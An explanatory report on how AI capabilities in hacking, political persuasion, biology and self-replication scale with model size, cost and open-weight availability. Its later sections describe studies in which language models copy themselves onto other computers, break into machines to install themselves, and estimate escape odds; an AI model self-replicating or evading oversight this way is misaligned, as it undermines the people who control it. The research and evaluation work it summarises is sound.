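| Kimi K2 | 32 billion | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | A− |
| DeepSeek R1 | 37 billion | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | B− |
| Codestral 2508 | Not stated | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | D |

The models reported a flaw in all 20 runs on the vulnerable code, but also in 13 of 19 runs on the repaired code. They were therefore only about 1.5 times as likely to report a flaw when it was there as when it wasn't. A program that always answered "vulnerable" would also have had a perfect score on the vulnerable code.

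The repaired function is a hard test because it differs from the flawed one by a single check, and Fort thinks his prompt encouraged the models to look for flaws. The models might raise fewer false alarms on ordinary code. GPT-OSS-120b raised none in three runs, but three runs are too few to show that it is reliable. A model that raised false alarms half the time would get all three right one time in eight.

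Fort's main conclusion is that hacking skill is "jagged", meaning it does not rise smoothly with a model's size or price. In another exercise, he showed over 25 models a short program that looks vulnerable but isn't. GPT-OSS-20b recognized that the program was safe, while the larger GPT-OSS-120b and most of Anthropic's older models did not. Most models had only one attempt at this exercise, so some of the differences in ranking could be chance, and Opus 4.6 has since passed. The table still partly supports his conclusion, because the model with 5.1 billion active parameters did better than models with six or seven times as many.

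Fort also asked the models how someone might exploit the FreeBSD flaw. Their general reasoning was sound, but none found the solution that Mythos Preview had used to get round a practical obstacle. Several proposed other solutions, which nobody has tested.

AISLE sells a system that finds and repairs vulnerabilities using models from several companies, so Fort's claim that the system matters more than the model is also an argument for his company's product. He acknowledges the main weakness of the test, that the models received the right code and sometimes a hint about what to consider. Their results are therefore an upper limit on how well they would do in an unaided search.

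### Searching a whole file

Semgrep, which makes code-scanning software, tested how much of AISLE's result depended on giving models the right function. Its *Needles and haystacks* (2026) asked five models to find the same OpenBSD and FreeBSD flaws, first in a whole file and then in the relevant function alone. Semgrep ran every test eight times. The models were Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two that Semgrep classed as open-source, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen 3.6-plus.

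When given whole files, the models named the right function as their main finding in only 3 of 80 runs. In another 18, they mentioned it but prioritized a different suspicion. The expensive models were not consistently better. Opus 4.6 missed the OpenBSD flaw all eight times, while Qwen 3.6-plus mentioned the right function every time but made it the main finding only once.

Most models did much better when they had only the function to examine. On the FreeBSD flaw, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 recognised the problem and part of how it worked in all eight runs, and Qwen 3.6-plus did so in six. The OpenBSD flaw has three elements. Opus 4.6 and Qwen 3.6-plus usually found two of them, and each found all three only once. Gemini 3.1 Pro never recognised the OpenBSD flaw, although it had recognised the FreeBSD one in every run.

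These results weaken AISLE's claim that any cheap model can now find such flaws, but they don't show that only Mythos Preview could have found them. Semgrep did not test Mythos Preview. The five models it tested answered a single prompt, whereas Anthropic's could run the program and check their ideas. Anthropic also needed many more attempts, about a thousand for all of OpenBSD. A model that succeeds in 10% of runs has a 43% chance of failing eight times in a row, so eight runs can easily miss a useful skill. Semgrep points out that running a cheap model ten times can make sense if each run costs a tenth as much.

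Semgrep also had a commercial interest in its result. It found that models do better when conventional software first picks out the suspicious code, and it called this finding "not unwelcome", since its own products can do that job.

### A large open model and a small distilled one

A third test gave open models the tools and repeated attempts that the first two tests lacked. The security researcher Niels Provos described it in August 2026 on the blog of APNIC, which allocates internet addresses in the Asia-Pacific region. Provos knew the OpenBSD flaw well because he had added the faulty code in 1998.

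He built a workflow in which a coordinating agent chooses which specialist agent acts next. The coordinator relies on a journal of what the specialists have tried and found, and never reads the program itself. Each specialist starts afresh with notes saved on disk, so no agent has to keep the whole investigation in its working context. Agents must also test a suspected flaw by running code, because reading alone produces too many false alarms.

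Provos reproduced the discovery of the OpenBSD flaw using Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, with some manual steering. He then switched to GLM 5.1, a large open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.AI. It ran the whole discovery process and found a previously unknown flaw that had been in a widely used software library for 18 years. This is much stronger evidence of skill than recognising a published flaw, because nobody had told the model where to look.

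GLM 5.1 needed more tokens, averaging 27 million per run compared with about 10 million for Opus or Sonnet. At Z.AI's prices, an investigation with GLM 5.1 cost about $30, roughly the same as one with Sonnet, while one with Opus cost about $150. Provos also guided the stronger Opus 4.7 in judging how serious the new flaw was. It eventually refused to help further, which he contrasts with the freedom of an attacker who uses an open-weight model without safeguards.

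Provos had hoped to run everything on an ordinary workstation, but the small distilled version of Qwen 3.5 that he tried could not run the workflow. GLM 5.1 therefore ran on Z.AI's hardware throughout. He tried only one small model in one workflow, so a better small model might succeed. But the failure fits the evidence that distilled models keep much of their teacher's skill on short problems and become unreliable on long ones.

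### Which steps need a strong model

The three tests are easier to reconcile if one divides an attack on software into four steps: searching for suspicious code, recognising the flaw in it, verifying that the flaw is real, and writing an exploit. AISLE's test covered mainly the second step. Semgrep's whole-file test added some searching, and Provos's workflow covered the first three steps.

Of the skills used in a cyberattack, recognising a flaw in code requires the least capable model. Several cheap models can recognise at least the common kinds of flaw when given the relevant code. Results vary widely for subtler flaws, and models with more parameters aren't reliably better at recognising them.

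Searching code for vulnerabilities can rely on quantity. At $0.11 per million tokens, the $20,000 that Anthropic spent on OpenBSD would pay for a model to read about 180 billion tokens, or a 100-million-token codebase 1,800 times. Fort compares this to having a thousand adequate detectives search everywhere instead of one brilliant detective who has to guess where to look.

Cheap models also flag code that has no flaws. Suppose that the codebase has 100,000 functions, ten of them with serious flaws, and that a cheap model catches all ten but raises a false alarm on 1% of the others. One pass costs about $11 and produces roughly 1,000 false alarms. At the false-alarm rate in Fort's test of the repaired function, it would produce over 68,000. Semgrep's whole-file results suggest that models also devote much of their analysis to mistaken suspicions.

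The success of a cheap search therefore depends on verification, which is partly mechanical. Standard tools can reliably detect when a test input has triggered an error in how a program uses memory, and when Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 bugs that Opus 4.6 had found this way, all of them were real. But a model still has to work out an input that triggers the error. Epoch AI thinks that Mythos Preview's skill at exploiting flaws partly explains its low rate of false alarms, because trying to exploit a flaw is a good way to find out whether it exists.

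A strong model doesn't have to examine everything, however. In the same example, if a strong model cost $1 per function, checking all of them would cost $100,000, while checking only the thousand or so that the cheap model had flagged would cost about $1,000. The strong model would still be necessary, but it would do only about a hundredth of the work. Someone with limited access to a frontier model, or with a large open-weight one, could search much more code by using small models to screen it first.

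Of the skills used in cyberattacks, exploit writing depends most on a strong model. Opus 4.6 was good at finding flaws but almost never managed to exploit them. Months later, Kimi K3 completed no exploits in the browser test ExploitBench, despite strong general scores. The gap between finding and exploiting flaws matters more to attackers than to defenders, who can repair a flaw without knowing how to exploit it. Cheap models may therefore help defenders first, if someone has time to deal with the false alarms.

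### How far open-weight models lag

In July 2026 AISI measured how long open-weight models took to match the hacking skill of the best closed ones. It paired an open model with an earlier closed model that had about the same score and compared their release dates. The lag was 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open models released from January to September 2025.

The lower end of the range comes from 70 short tasks, from problems for a technically minded beginner to ones that require over ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Z.AI's GLM-5.2, released in June, matched February's Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex at every level of difficulty. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

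The lag was longer on simulated network attacks. In the 32-step attack that Mythos Preview had completed in April, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. It kept up with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the frontier of hacking even when it was new. AISI treats this comparison as weaker evidence because it has few simulated networks, but the results are what one would expect if errors accumulate over long tasks. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the AI security testing company Irregular, similarly attributes most of the remaining gap for Kimi K3, a later open model, to reliability over long operations and less to basic knowledge of hacking.

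The open models were cheaper on short tasks as well as in the network attack. On tasks that both models always solved, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17. DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50.

The open models Kimi K3, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro are all far too large for a home computer. AISI's study therefore measures how quickly rival developers can reproduce a skill and sell it cheaply, but provides little evidence about how small a model with that skill can be. No model that fits on a gaming graphics card completed a network attack in any of the tests described here.

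A lag in months can also stay the same while the gap in ability grows. GLM-5.2 was 4 to 7 months behind by AISI's measure, but two months before GLM-5.2's release, Mythos Preview had jumped well ahead of everything the study used for comparison. AISI warned that its result did not predict whether open models would match that jump as quickly.

Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps in the network attack, well ahead of GLM-5.2's 11, but UK AISI and CAISI found that the best American models averaged 28.5. GLM-5.2 scored 24% on ExploitBench, somewhat below Kimi K3.

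The Decoder suggests that distillation, or training on another model's outputs, may explain why Kimi K3 was so much weaker at hacking than at other things. An American official had accused its developer, Moonshot, of training it on outputs from Anthropic's models. A distilled model learns mainly what appears in those outputs, and a closed model with safeguards would produce few exploits. The explanation is plausible, but it depends on an unproven accusation, and Moonshot may have put less effort into hacking than into other skills.

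### Time horizons for hacking

Another way to express the lag is by time horizon, which is the length of the tasks that a model completes with a given probability. Length is measured by how long a human expert would take. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* uses a probability of 80%, at which Sonnet 4.5, for example, had a horizon of 16 minutes.

In February 2026 AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Three months earlier, it had estimated 8 months. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, tested ten professional security experts for comparison and estimates a doubling time of 5.7 months for models since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. At AISI's February rate, the best models have a horizon about 1.8 to 2.8 times as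 long as that of a model 4 to 7 months behind them.

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 did much better than the trend, but AISI could not say by how much. Its longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. For two-thirds of the tasks or slightly fewer, AISI also relied on experts' estimates of completion times instead of timing people. The trend seems more reliable than the individual horizons, since leaving out any one model from before Mythos Preview kept the doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

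### What longer attempts add

All of these horizons depend on how much inference compute the tester allows. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes tests, run with Irregular, that gave models much larger token budgets than usual. Models from November 2025 made good use of 10 to 50 times the usual number of tokens, while older models gained less. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the limit rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million.

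Average success rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the budget:

success rate ≈ a + b × log₂(tokens)

Each doubling of tokens thus adds about the same number of percentage points, b. In AISI's illustration, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million. The larger budget is 25 times the smaller, or about 4.6 doublings, so b is about 5.4 points. If the line continued, reaching 55% would take another 25-fold increase, to 1.25 billion tokens.

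Spending those 50 million tokens on 25 short attempts is not necessarily better. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, at least one would succeed 72% of the time, but 5% is an average over many tasks. A model might solve a few easy tasks almost every time and have no chance at the rest without a longer attempt, in which case repeating short attempts would achieve nothing. AISI and Irregular suggest finding the best budget per attempt by calculating the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This tends to fall as the budget grows, then rise once the extra tokens go mostly to attempts that have already gone wrong.

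Even long attempts are cheap for a serious attacker. With a limit of 50 million tokens, AISI's attempts cost about $10 on average and at most $60.

*Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, a summary of the Lyptus study, reports an even larger effect. GPT-5.3 Codex had a horizon of 3.1 hours at a 50% success rate, which rose to 10.5 hours when the researchers repeated its failed tasks with 10 million tokens. At the study's doubling time of 5.7 months, that gain equals about ten months of progress. But some of it probably came from the second chance, because the researchers repeated only the failed tasks.

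A user of a weaker open-weight model can therefore make up part of the lag by using more tokens on each attempt. They probably can't make up all of it, because newer models gain more from extra tokens, and GLM-5.2 stopped making progress in the network attack well before it had used its 100 million tokens.

Hacking seems to benefit from inference compute more than many other skills do. The Decoder reports a wider AISI study in which extra tokens helped most when a model could check its own work, for example by running code. On a medical benchmark without such feedback, all models reached their best scores within the standard budget. Across 289 programming and hacking tasks, the number of tokens models needed rose as a power of the time a human expert would take. A model that costs little to run on a short test because it uses few tokens may therefore become expensive during a long attack.

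### Open models reach the level of Mythos 5

By the end of 2026, the 32-step attack was no longer hard enough to separate the best models, so AISI built more difficult networks. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no route that its designers deliberately left open. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that, with their safeguards against hacking switched off, these two closed OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

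On slightly easier networks, an open-weight model has now caught up with the frontier models of June. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares Moonshot's model, which the company released in October and whose parameters it published in November, with the successor to Mythos Preview. The networks have basic defences such as real-time antivirus software, according to Data Governance Signal's *UK AI Security Institute finds open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos*. On one of them, Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and Mythos 5 in 2 of 10, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Kimi K3.1 Pro also completed a harder version once, but neither model completed Zero Energy.

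A successful attack with Kimi K3.1 Pro cost about $42, according to *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026). The model refused none of AISI's tasks, so nobody had to remove safeguards first.

AISI concludes that open models' lag behind closed ones has broadly held at 4 to 7 months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds a slightly longer lag on Epoch AI's hacking index, where Z.AI's GLM-5.3 was the best open model. Open models have therefore followed the jump of spring 2026 about as quickly as they followed earlier, smaller advances, but the best closed models can now break into networks that open models can't yet.

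Kimi K3.1 Pro has the same base model as Kimi K3, so its progress came from further training, not greater size, even though Moonshot had cut hacking data from the training material. The exact size of the improvement is unknown because AISI has not published results for Kimi K3 on the new networks. But the progress resembles what Anthropic described for Mythos Preview, whose hacking improved as a side effect of general training in programming and long tasks. Moonshot's further training started from a base model that was already very large.

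## Biology, persuasion and self-replication

The hacking tasks that depend most on a strong model are writing exploits and sustaining long attacks. Other dangerous capabilities depend on size in different ways. The evidence on the effect of size is clearest for persuasion, because researchers have compared models of very different sizes after giving them the same further training.

### What more compute adds to persuasion

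The largest comparison is *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025). Nearly 77,000 British adults discussed political issues with 19 language models, which argued for positions the researchers had chosen, in conversations that lasted nine minutes on average. Participants then rated their agreement with the position on a 100-point scale, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of a control group that had no such conversation.

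On average, a model trained with ten times as much compute moved opinions by 1.59 points more (95% interval 1.07 to 2.13). To separate the effect of size from that of later training, the researchers gave a group of open models identical training for conversation, and the gain within that group was 1.83 points. Frontier models moved opinions by about 10.6 points, so another tenfold increase in compute would make them roughly 15% more persuasive.

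Among models that companies had trained further in their own ways, compute had no reliable effect:

| Model | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Change in opinion (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2024 version | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 8.62 |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 version | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 11.76 |
| GPT-4.5 | 2.1 × 10²⁶ | 10.51 |
| Grok 3 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | 9.05 |

The two versions of GPT-4o are probably the same size, yet the newer one was 3.5 points ahead in a direct comparison. At 1.59 points per tenfold increase in compute, a developer would need about 160 times the compute to gain as much from scale. The compute figures are outsiders' estimates, and the one for GPT-4.5 is about a twentieth of the figure Mertens and colleagues used. But the GPT-4o comparison doesn't depend on these estimates.

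Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that further training and better instructions will probably raise the persuasiveness of frontier models more than scale will. Across the whole study, compute varied about 64,000-fold, from a Qwen model with half a billion parameters to Grok 3. At 1.59 points per tenfold increase, that range corresponds to 7.6 points, more than twice the gap between the two versions of GPT-4o. Scale therefore does a lot to turn a poor persuader into a good one, but raising a model that already persuades well by another 1.59 points takes ten times as much compute.

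### A small model with a large judge

Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, can run on a gaming graphics card. Hackenburg and colleagues tried two ways of making this model and the 405-billion-parameter version more persuasive. Training the models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from an earlier stage of the study made no significant difference. In the second method, the models wrote at least 12 possible replies at each turn, and a separate model, called a reward model, chose the one it predicted would be most persuasive. With this method, the small model's persuasive effect rose from about 6 points to about 9, which matched the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

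Scale would have produced a similar gain. The larger Llama took about 50 times as much compute to train as the smaller one. At 1.83 points per tenfold increase in compute, that would add 3.1 points.

Hackenburg said in the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025) that very small models "can be fine-tuned to be as persuasive as massive, proprietary AI systems". But training the small model itself achieved little. The small model wrote the replies, but for each one the system also used a reward model, which was a version of GPT-4o, a frontier model, that the researchers had trained on 56,283 conversations.

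Someone who wanted to do this without a large company's model would need another judge and tens of thousands of conversations with people whose change of opinion had been measured. Collecting those conversations may be harder than finding the compute. However, a small model can sometimes acquire the judge's knowledge. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) describes an experiment in which a small model learned from another model's explanations of why some tweets persuade better than others. It then surpassed models like GPT-4 at making texts more persuasive.

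### Persuasion and accuracy

The most effective instruction in the *Science* study was to provide plenty of facts and evidence. Models given this instruction moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told just to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring the argument to the individual added only 0.4 points. Each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with 0.3 more points of persuasion.

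Many of the extra claims were wrong. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The reward model also lowered the accuracy of the two Llama models by about 2 percentage points. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that a system combining the most persuasive model, instructions and training would move opinions by 15.9 points, and that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with an average of 16% in the study.

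The false claims don't seem to be what persuades people. When the researchers told the larger Llama to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The more likely explanation is that a model pressed for more facts runs short of true ones. Among the open models with identical further training, larger ones were more accurate, so scale improves the quality of the argument. But a propagandist who doesn't care about accuracy has less reason to pay for a large model.

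About 40% of GPT-4o's effect remained a month later, which is substantial for a single conversation. However, these effects were measured in paid survey participants, and it is unclear how many people would otherwise choose to spend nine minutes debating politics with a chatbot.

### Why short messages benefit less from scale

*Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier experiment that tested written messages instead of conversations. It involved 25,982 American adults, and those in the AI group each read one message of 150 to 250 words from one of 24 models. A model of average size moved opinions by 5.8 points. Models with 7 to 13 billion parameters did about as well as GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, the frontier models of the time, and no model did significantly better than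 messages written by the researchers.

In the planned analysis, persuasion rose by 1.26 points per unit of the natural logarithm of the parameter count, or 2.9 points for a model ten times larger. A curve that levels off fitted the data somewhat better. Going from 300 billion to 30 trillion parameters would add 5.8 points under the logarithmic formula but only 1.25 under the other curve. The experiment is good evidence that small models can write persuasive messages, but weaker evidence that large ones are near a ceiling, partly because the sizes of the two frontier models were guesses.

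The researchers looked for features of the messages that might explain why larger models were more persuasive, such as length, emotional language and readability. The only feature that predicted persuasiveness was whether the messages were coherent, stayed on topic and argued for the assigned side. Frontier models already did this perfectly, so making them larger could improve little. Conversation is more demanding because the model has to answer objections with relevant information, which may be why the later study found steadier gains from compute.

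### What general models know about biology

Accurate knowledge matters more in biology than in political persuasion, because a mistake in laboratory advice can ruin an experiment, while a false claim in a political conversation can pass unnoticed. The Virology Capabilities Test measures this knowledge with difficult practical questions about laboratory problems. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that the leading reasoning model in the original 2025 study outperformed 94% of expert virologists, even on questions from their own specialities.

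Tests by AISI, a British government body, support the same conclusion. In mid-2024, AISI first saw a model beat PhD-level experts at troubleshooting experiments. By late 2025, every frontier model it tested did, and the best scored almost 90% higher than the experts' score of 44%. Models also began to outperform experts on questions that included photographs of laboratory work. The photographs matter because a beginner may not know how to describe what has gone wrong.

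None of these results isolates the effect of size, but a recent open-weight model helps to show how much computation such knowledge now takes. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) places Beam among the highest scorers on the text-only part of the virology test. Beam has 501 billion parameters, of which 23.4 billion are active for each token, and it trained on 23.8 trillion tokens. By the 6ND rule, its pretraining took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is about a thirtieth of 10²⁶ FLOP, a level that most of this year's Claude models stayed below. The comparison understates Beam's total computation because it leaves out four weeks of reinforcement learning on 10,500 chips, which may have used more computation than pretraining.

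So a model no longer needs a very large training run to give strong answers about virology. It may still need many parameters, because knowledge seems to depend on a model's total size, as the earlier comparison of two Qwen models suggested.

### From good answers to laboratory work

Harm depends on what a person can do with a model's answers. Zhang and colleagues gave beginners eight sets of biology tasks on a computer. Some had access to several leading models from 2025, and others had only the internet. Those with models were about four times as accurate, with a 95% interval of 2.6 to 6.9. They also beat experts on three of the four task sets that allowed a comparison, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The models often did better alone than the beginners did with their help, so the beginners either did not use or overruled some of the best advice.

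AISI found a similar benefit in planning. Non-experts who used frontier models to write a laboratory plan had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible one compared with people who used only the internet. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, 4.7 times the odds would mean a 54% success rate for the group using models, which is 2.7 times as high.

The benefit shrank when beginners had to carry out the work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete tasks that together model the production of a virus. Of these, 77 could use the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biological requests. Four of them completed the central sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 who had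 only the internet.

With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.6. A larger share of the AI group also reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. The trial therefore makes a very large benefit from those models unlikely but does not rule out a useful one.

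Participants in both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, which suggests that much of what they lacked was practical technique. By contrast, AISI reports that in its internal studies, beginners with a model could succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and those who used it more were more likely to succeed. The link between use and success may exist because more diligent people both used the model more and succeeded more often. Hong and colleagues found no significant relation between heavier use and success on the one task they could analyse this way.

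These trials used models from 2025, and today's models are considerably stronger. A more capable model might notice more mistakes in photographs or give fewer wrong recommendations. It would still need a person to do the physical work, so progress in laboratory work will probably lag behind progress on written tests.

### Specialised biological models

Some biological models learn from proteins or DNA instead of ordinary text. They can't hold a conversation or teach laboratory technique, but they can do narrow scientific tasks that general models do badly, with far fewer parameters. AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, has about 93 million parameters, less than a thousandth as many as GPT-3. Its purpose is benign, but it shows that the size of a chatbot is a poor guide to the size a specialised tool needs. A 2023 US executive order accordingly made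 the reporting threshold a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences than for general models.

If a specialised model produced a dangerous biological design, someone would still have to judge whether it was sound and then make it. Such a model mainly helps people who already have those skills. General models could help more people by operating the specialised software for them. AISI found in 2025 that models with access to biological software and the internet could gather the information for a common design task, but still struggled to complete the whole design. A large general model and a small specialised one may therefore be more dangerous together than either is alone.

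### What a small model has read

Two models of the same size can contain very different knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each, using about 2.3 × 10²² FLOP per model. They trained one model on unfiltered text. For another, they removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list associated with dangerous biology, about 8% of the total, and replaced the lost text so that both models trained on the same amount.

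The two models did about equally well on tests of general knowledge and common sense. On questions used as a proxy for dangerous biological knowledge, the filtered model did much worse, and on the stricter of two versions it did no better than chance. The stricter version was important because always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the original multiple-choice test, compared with 25% for random guessing.

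The effects of filtering were also hard to reverse. Further training can usually undo a model's safeguards within a few hundred steps, but the filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of training on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

The protection is limited because filtering removed knowledge but left the model able to reason about new text. When O'Brien and colleagues gave a filtered model a passage that contained the answer, it could use the information about as well as an unfiltered model. A filtered model with a search tool could therefore recover some of what it had missed. The search tool would help a user most when the information is easy to find, but in that case the user could also find it without the model.

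Filtering training data seems to work better for biology than for hacking. Moonshot removed hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training, but the model kept most of its skill at writing exploits. One reason may be that Moonshot started from a base model that had already learned about hacking, whereas O'Brien and colleagues filtered from the beginning. Another is that a good programmer can work out much of hacking from how software behaves, but can't deduce an experimental result that nobody has described to them. Larger models might fill more of the gaps by combining harmless facts, but experiments on models with 6.9 billion parameters can't show how much.

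### Small models that copied themselves

To self-replicate, a model has to start a working copy of itself on another computer. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025) tested 32 models, giving each ten attempts. Eleven succeeded at least once. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B succeeded seven times, as often as a Mistral model with 123 billion parameters. Qwen2.5-14B succeeded three times, though the paper's introduction gives a success rate of 10% at 14 billion parameters, possibly because the test included a second model of about that size, Microsoft's Phi-4.

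Success at self-replication followed general ability more closely than size. It had a correlation of 0.69 with the models' scores on a broad benchmark, and no model that scored below 39 copied itself. Llama 3.3 70B completed 32% more of the intermediate stages than Llama 3.1 70B, an older model of the same size. Better training therefore enabled self-replication in models that had previously been too weak for it. Each model had only ten attempts, which is too few to rank the successful models. Models with fewer than 30 billion parameters also had only 40 minutes per attempt, while larger ones had two hours.

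The task was also fairly easy. The researchers told each model to copy itself, gave it a login for a suitable computer, and stored its parameters and start-up programs where it could find them. The model still had to work out a plan, install missing software and fix errors, but it had no security to overcome and nobody tried to stop it. Pan and colleagues mostly chose open-weight models because a closed model can't copy its own parameters unless it first steals them from its developer.

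Large size can even hinder self-replication, because a larger model takes longer to copy and far fewer machines can run it. At two bytes per parameter, a 14.8-billion-parameter model takes up about 30 gigabytes and would take four minutes to send over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters would take more than six hours even at one byte each, and running the copy would require at least 35 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each.

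### Stricter tests of self-replication

AISI's RepliBench tests installing a copy and keeping it running, along with steps that Pan and colleagues supplied, such as obtaining money and renting computers. On 11 of its 20 tasks, the best model of early 2023 had a success rate below 5%, while two frontier models exceeded 60% by summer 2025. The models did best at obtaining money and computing power, and had more trouble setting up copies and keeping access to the computers that ran them.

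*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed 50% on 15 of RepliBench's 20 groups of tasks, counting a task as solved if at least one of ten attempts worked. This standard is generous, since a model with a 6.7% chance of success per attempt would reach 50%. If a real escape required four steps of that difficulty, such a model would have about a 6% chance of completing them with ten tries at each step, but only about a 1 in 50,000 chance if its first failure exposed it.

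A 14-billion-parameter model replicated itself, yet AISI judged even frontier models unlikely to do so in real conditions. The findings differ because the tests differ. Pan and colleagues tested whether a model could install a complicated piece of software, in this case a copy of itself. RepliBench also tests whether a model could get the resources to do so, but it scores each step separately and in simplified form.

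The later paper *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* reports that language models can break into a computer and then install themselves there. This test is much closer to the feared scenario than one that provides a login, although success still depends on how well the target is defended. The models tested included a version of Qwen3.5 with 35 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, that runs on a single data-centre chip.

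*SOCK* (2025) tested eight frontier models on copying themselves and staying in operation, and found that the results depended more on efficiency than on raw capability alone. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) examined whether more than 20 AI agents would copy themselves under realistic pressures at work. Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4 both replicated successfully every time, but behaved very differently. Once a model can copy itself easily, its size is a poor guide to whether it will choose to. By December 2025, AISI had found no evidence of models spontaneously trying to copy themselves, though Pan and colleagues saw some do it without explicit instructions in scenarios designed to tempt them.

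### What makes a capability depend on scale

Scale matters less when a task has a fixed standard that smaller models can meet. A short political message needs to be coherent and on topic, and copying software to an open computer takes ordinary technical competence. Frontier models may have met those standards first, but better training now allows models with 7 to 14 billion parameters to meet them too, and making these models larger improves their performance on such tasks only a little.

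Biological advice depends more on scale because it draws on many stored facts, although which facts a model stores depends on its training text. Specialised models need much less scale because they learn one narrow subject. In laboratory work, the user's lack of practical skill can be the bigger limit, and a larger model can only partly make up for it.

Scale has the most lasting value when a task is long or when someone is working against the model, such as a defender who can respond to each improvement in attack. A 14-billion-parameter model that can copy itself onto an unguarded computer will still be able to do so next year. But it would probably need abilities much closer to those of frontier models to spread across networks that those models help defend.

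## How long a dangerous capability stays expensive

Mythos Preview completed AISI's simulated network attack in April 2026, and a much cheaper model did so three months later. During an interval like this, defenders have some time to prepare while only a few companies have the capability. Its length depends on how much more the leading developers spend than their followers, how fast costs fall, and how easily others can copy a finished model.

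### A rich developer and a poor one

In Pilz and colleagues' economic model, cheaper chips and better methods lower the budget needed for a given performance (the access effect) and raise the performance that a given budget buys (the performance effect). An example with two developers shows how long the access effect can take.

Suppose the cost of training a model to a given capability falls by a factor of four each year. Kembery cites an estimate that implies about this rate, a thousandfold fall in five years. Suppose also that a rich developer has a training budget of $1 billion, a poor one has $1 million, and a dangerous capability would cost $4 billion to train today.

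| Year | What the rich developer's budget buys, at today's prices | What the poor developer's budget buys, at today's prices |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 billion | $1 million |
| 1 | $4 billion | $4 million |
| 3 | $64 billion | $64 million |
| 6 | $4.1 trillion | $4.1 billion |

The rich developer gets the capability after one year and the poor one after six, a delay of five years. By then the rich developer can afford a thousand times as much training as the capability requires. In general,

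delay = ln R / ln g

where R is the ratio of the two budgets and g is the factor by which costs fall each year. A rival with a tenth of the rich developer's budget would wait about 20 months.

Pilz and colleagues conclude that the biggest spenders will usually encounter dangerous capabilities first. In their model, all developers have the same chips and methods at any given time, so whoever spends the most reaches each new capability first. The biggest spenders have also increased their budgets rapidly. GPT-3 cost about $4.6 million to train in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023. If the rich developer in the example doubled its budget every year, the poor developer would need another seven years to reach a capability that the rich one reached in year four.

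### When the biggest spender isn't first

This argument assumes that dangerous capabilities come from high general performance. Pilz and colleagues acknowledge that some may first appear in specialised models. The protein model AlphaFold took about 10²⁰ FLOP to train, roughly a thousandth of GPT-3's training compute. A laboratory with modest hardware could build a dangerous specialised model before any large AI company did.

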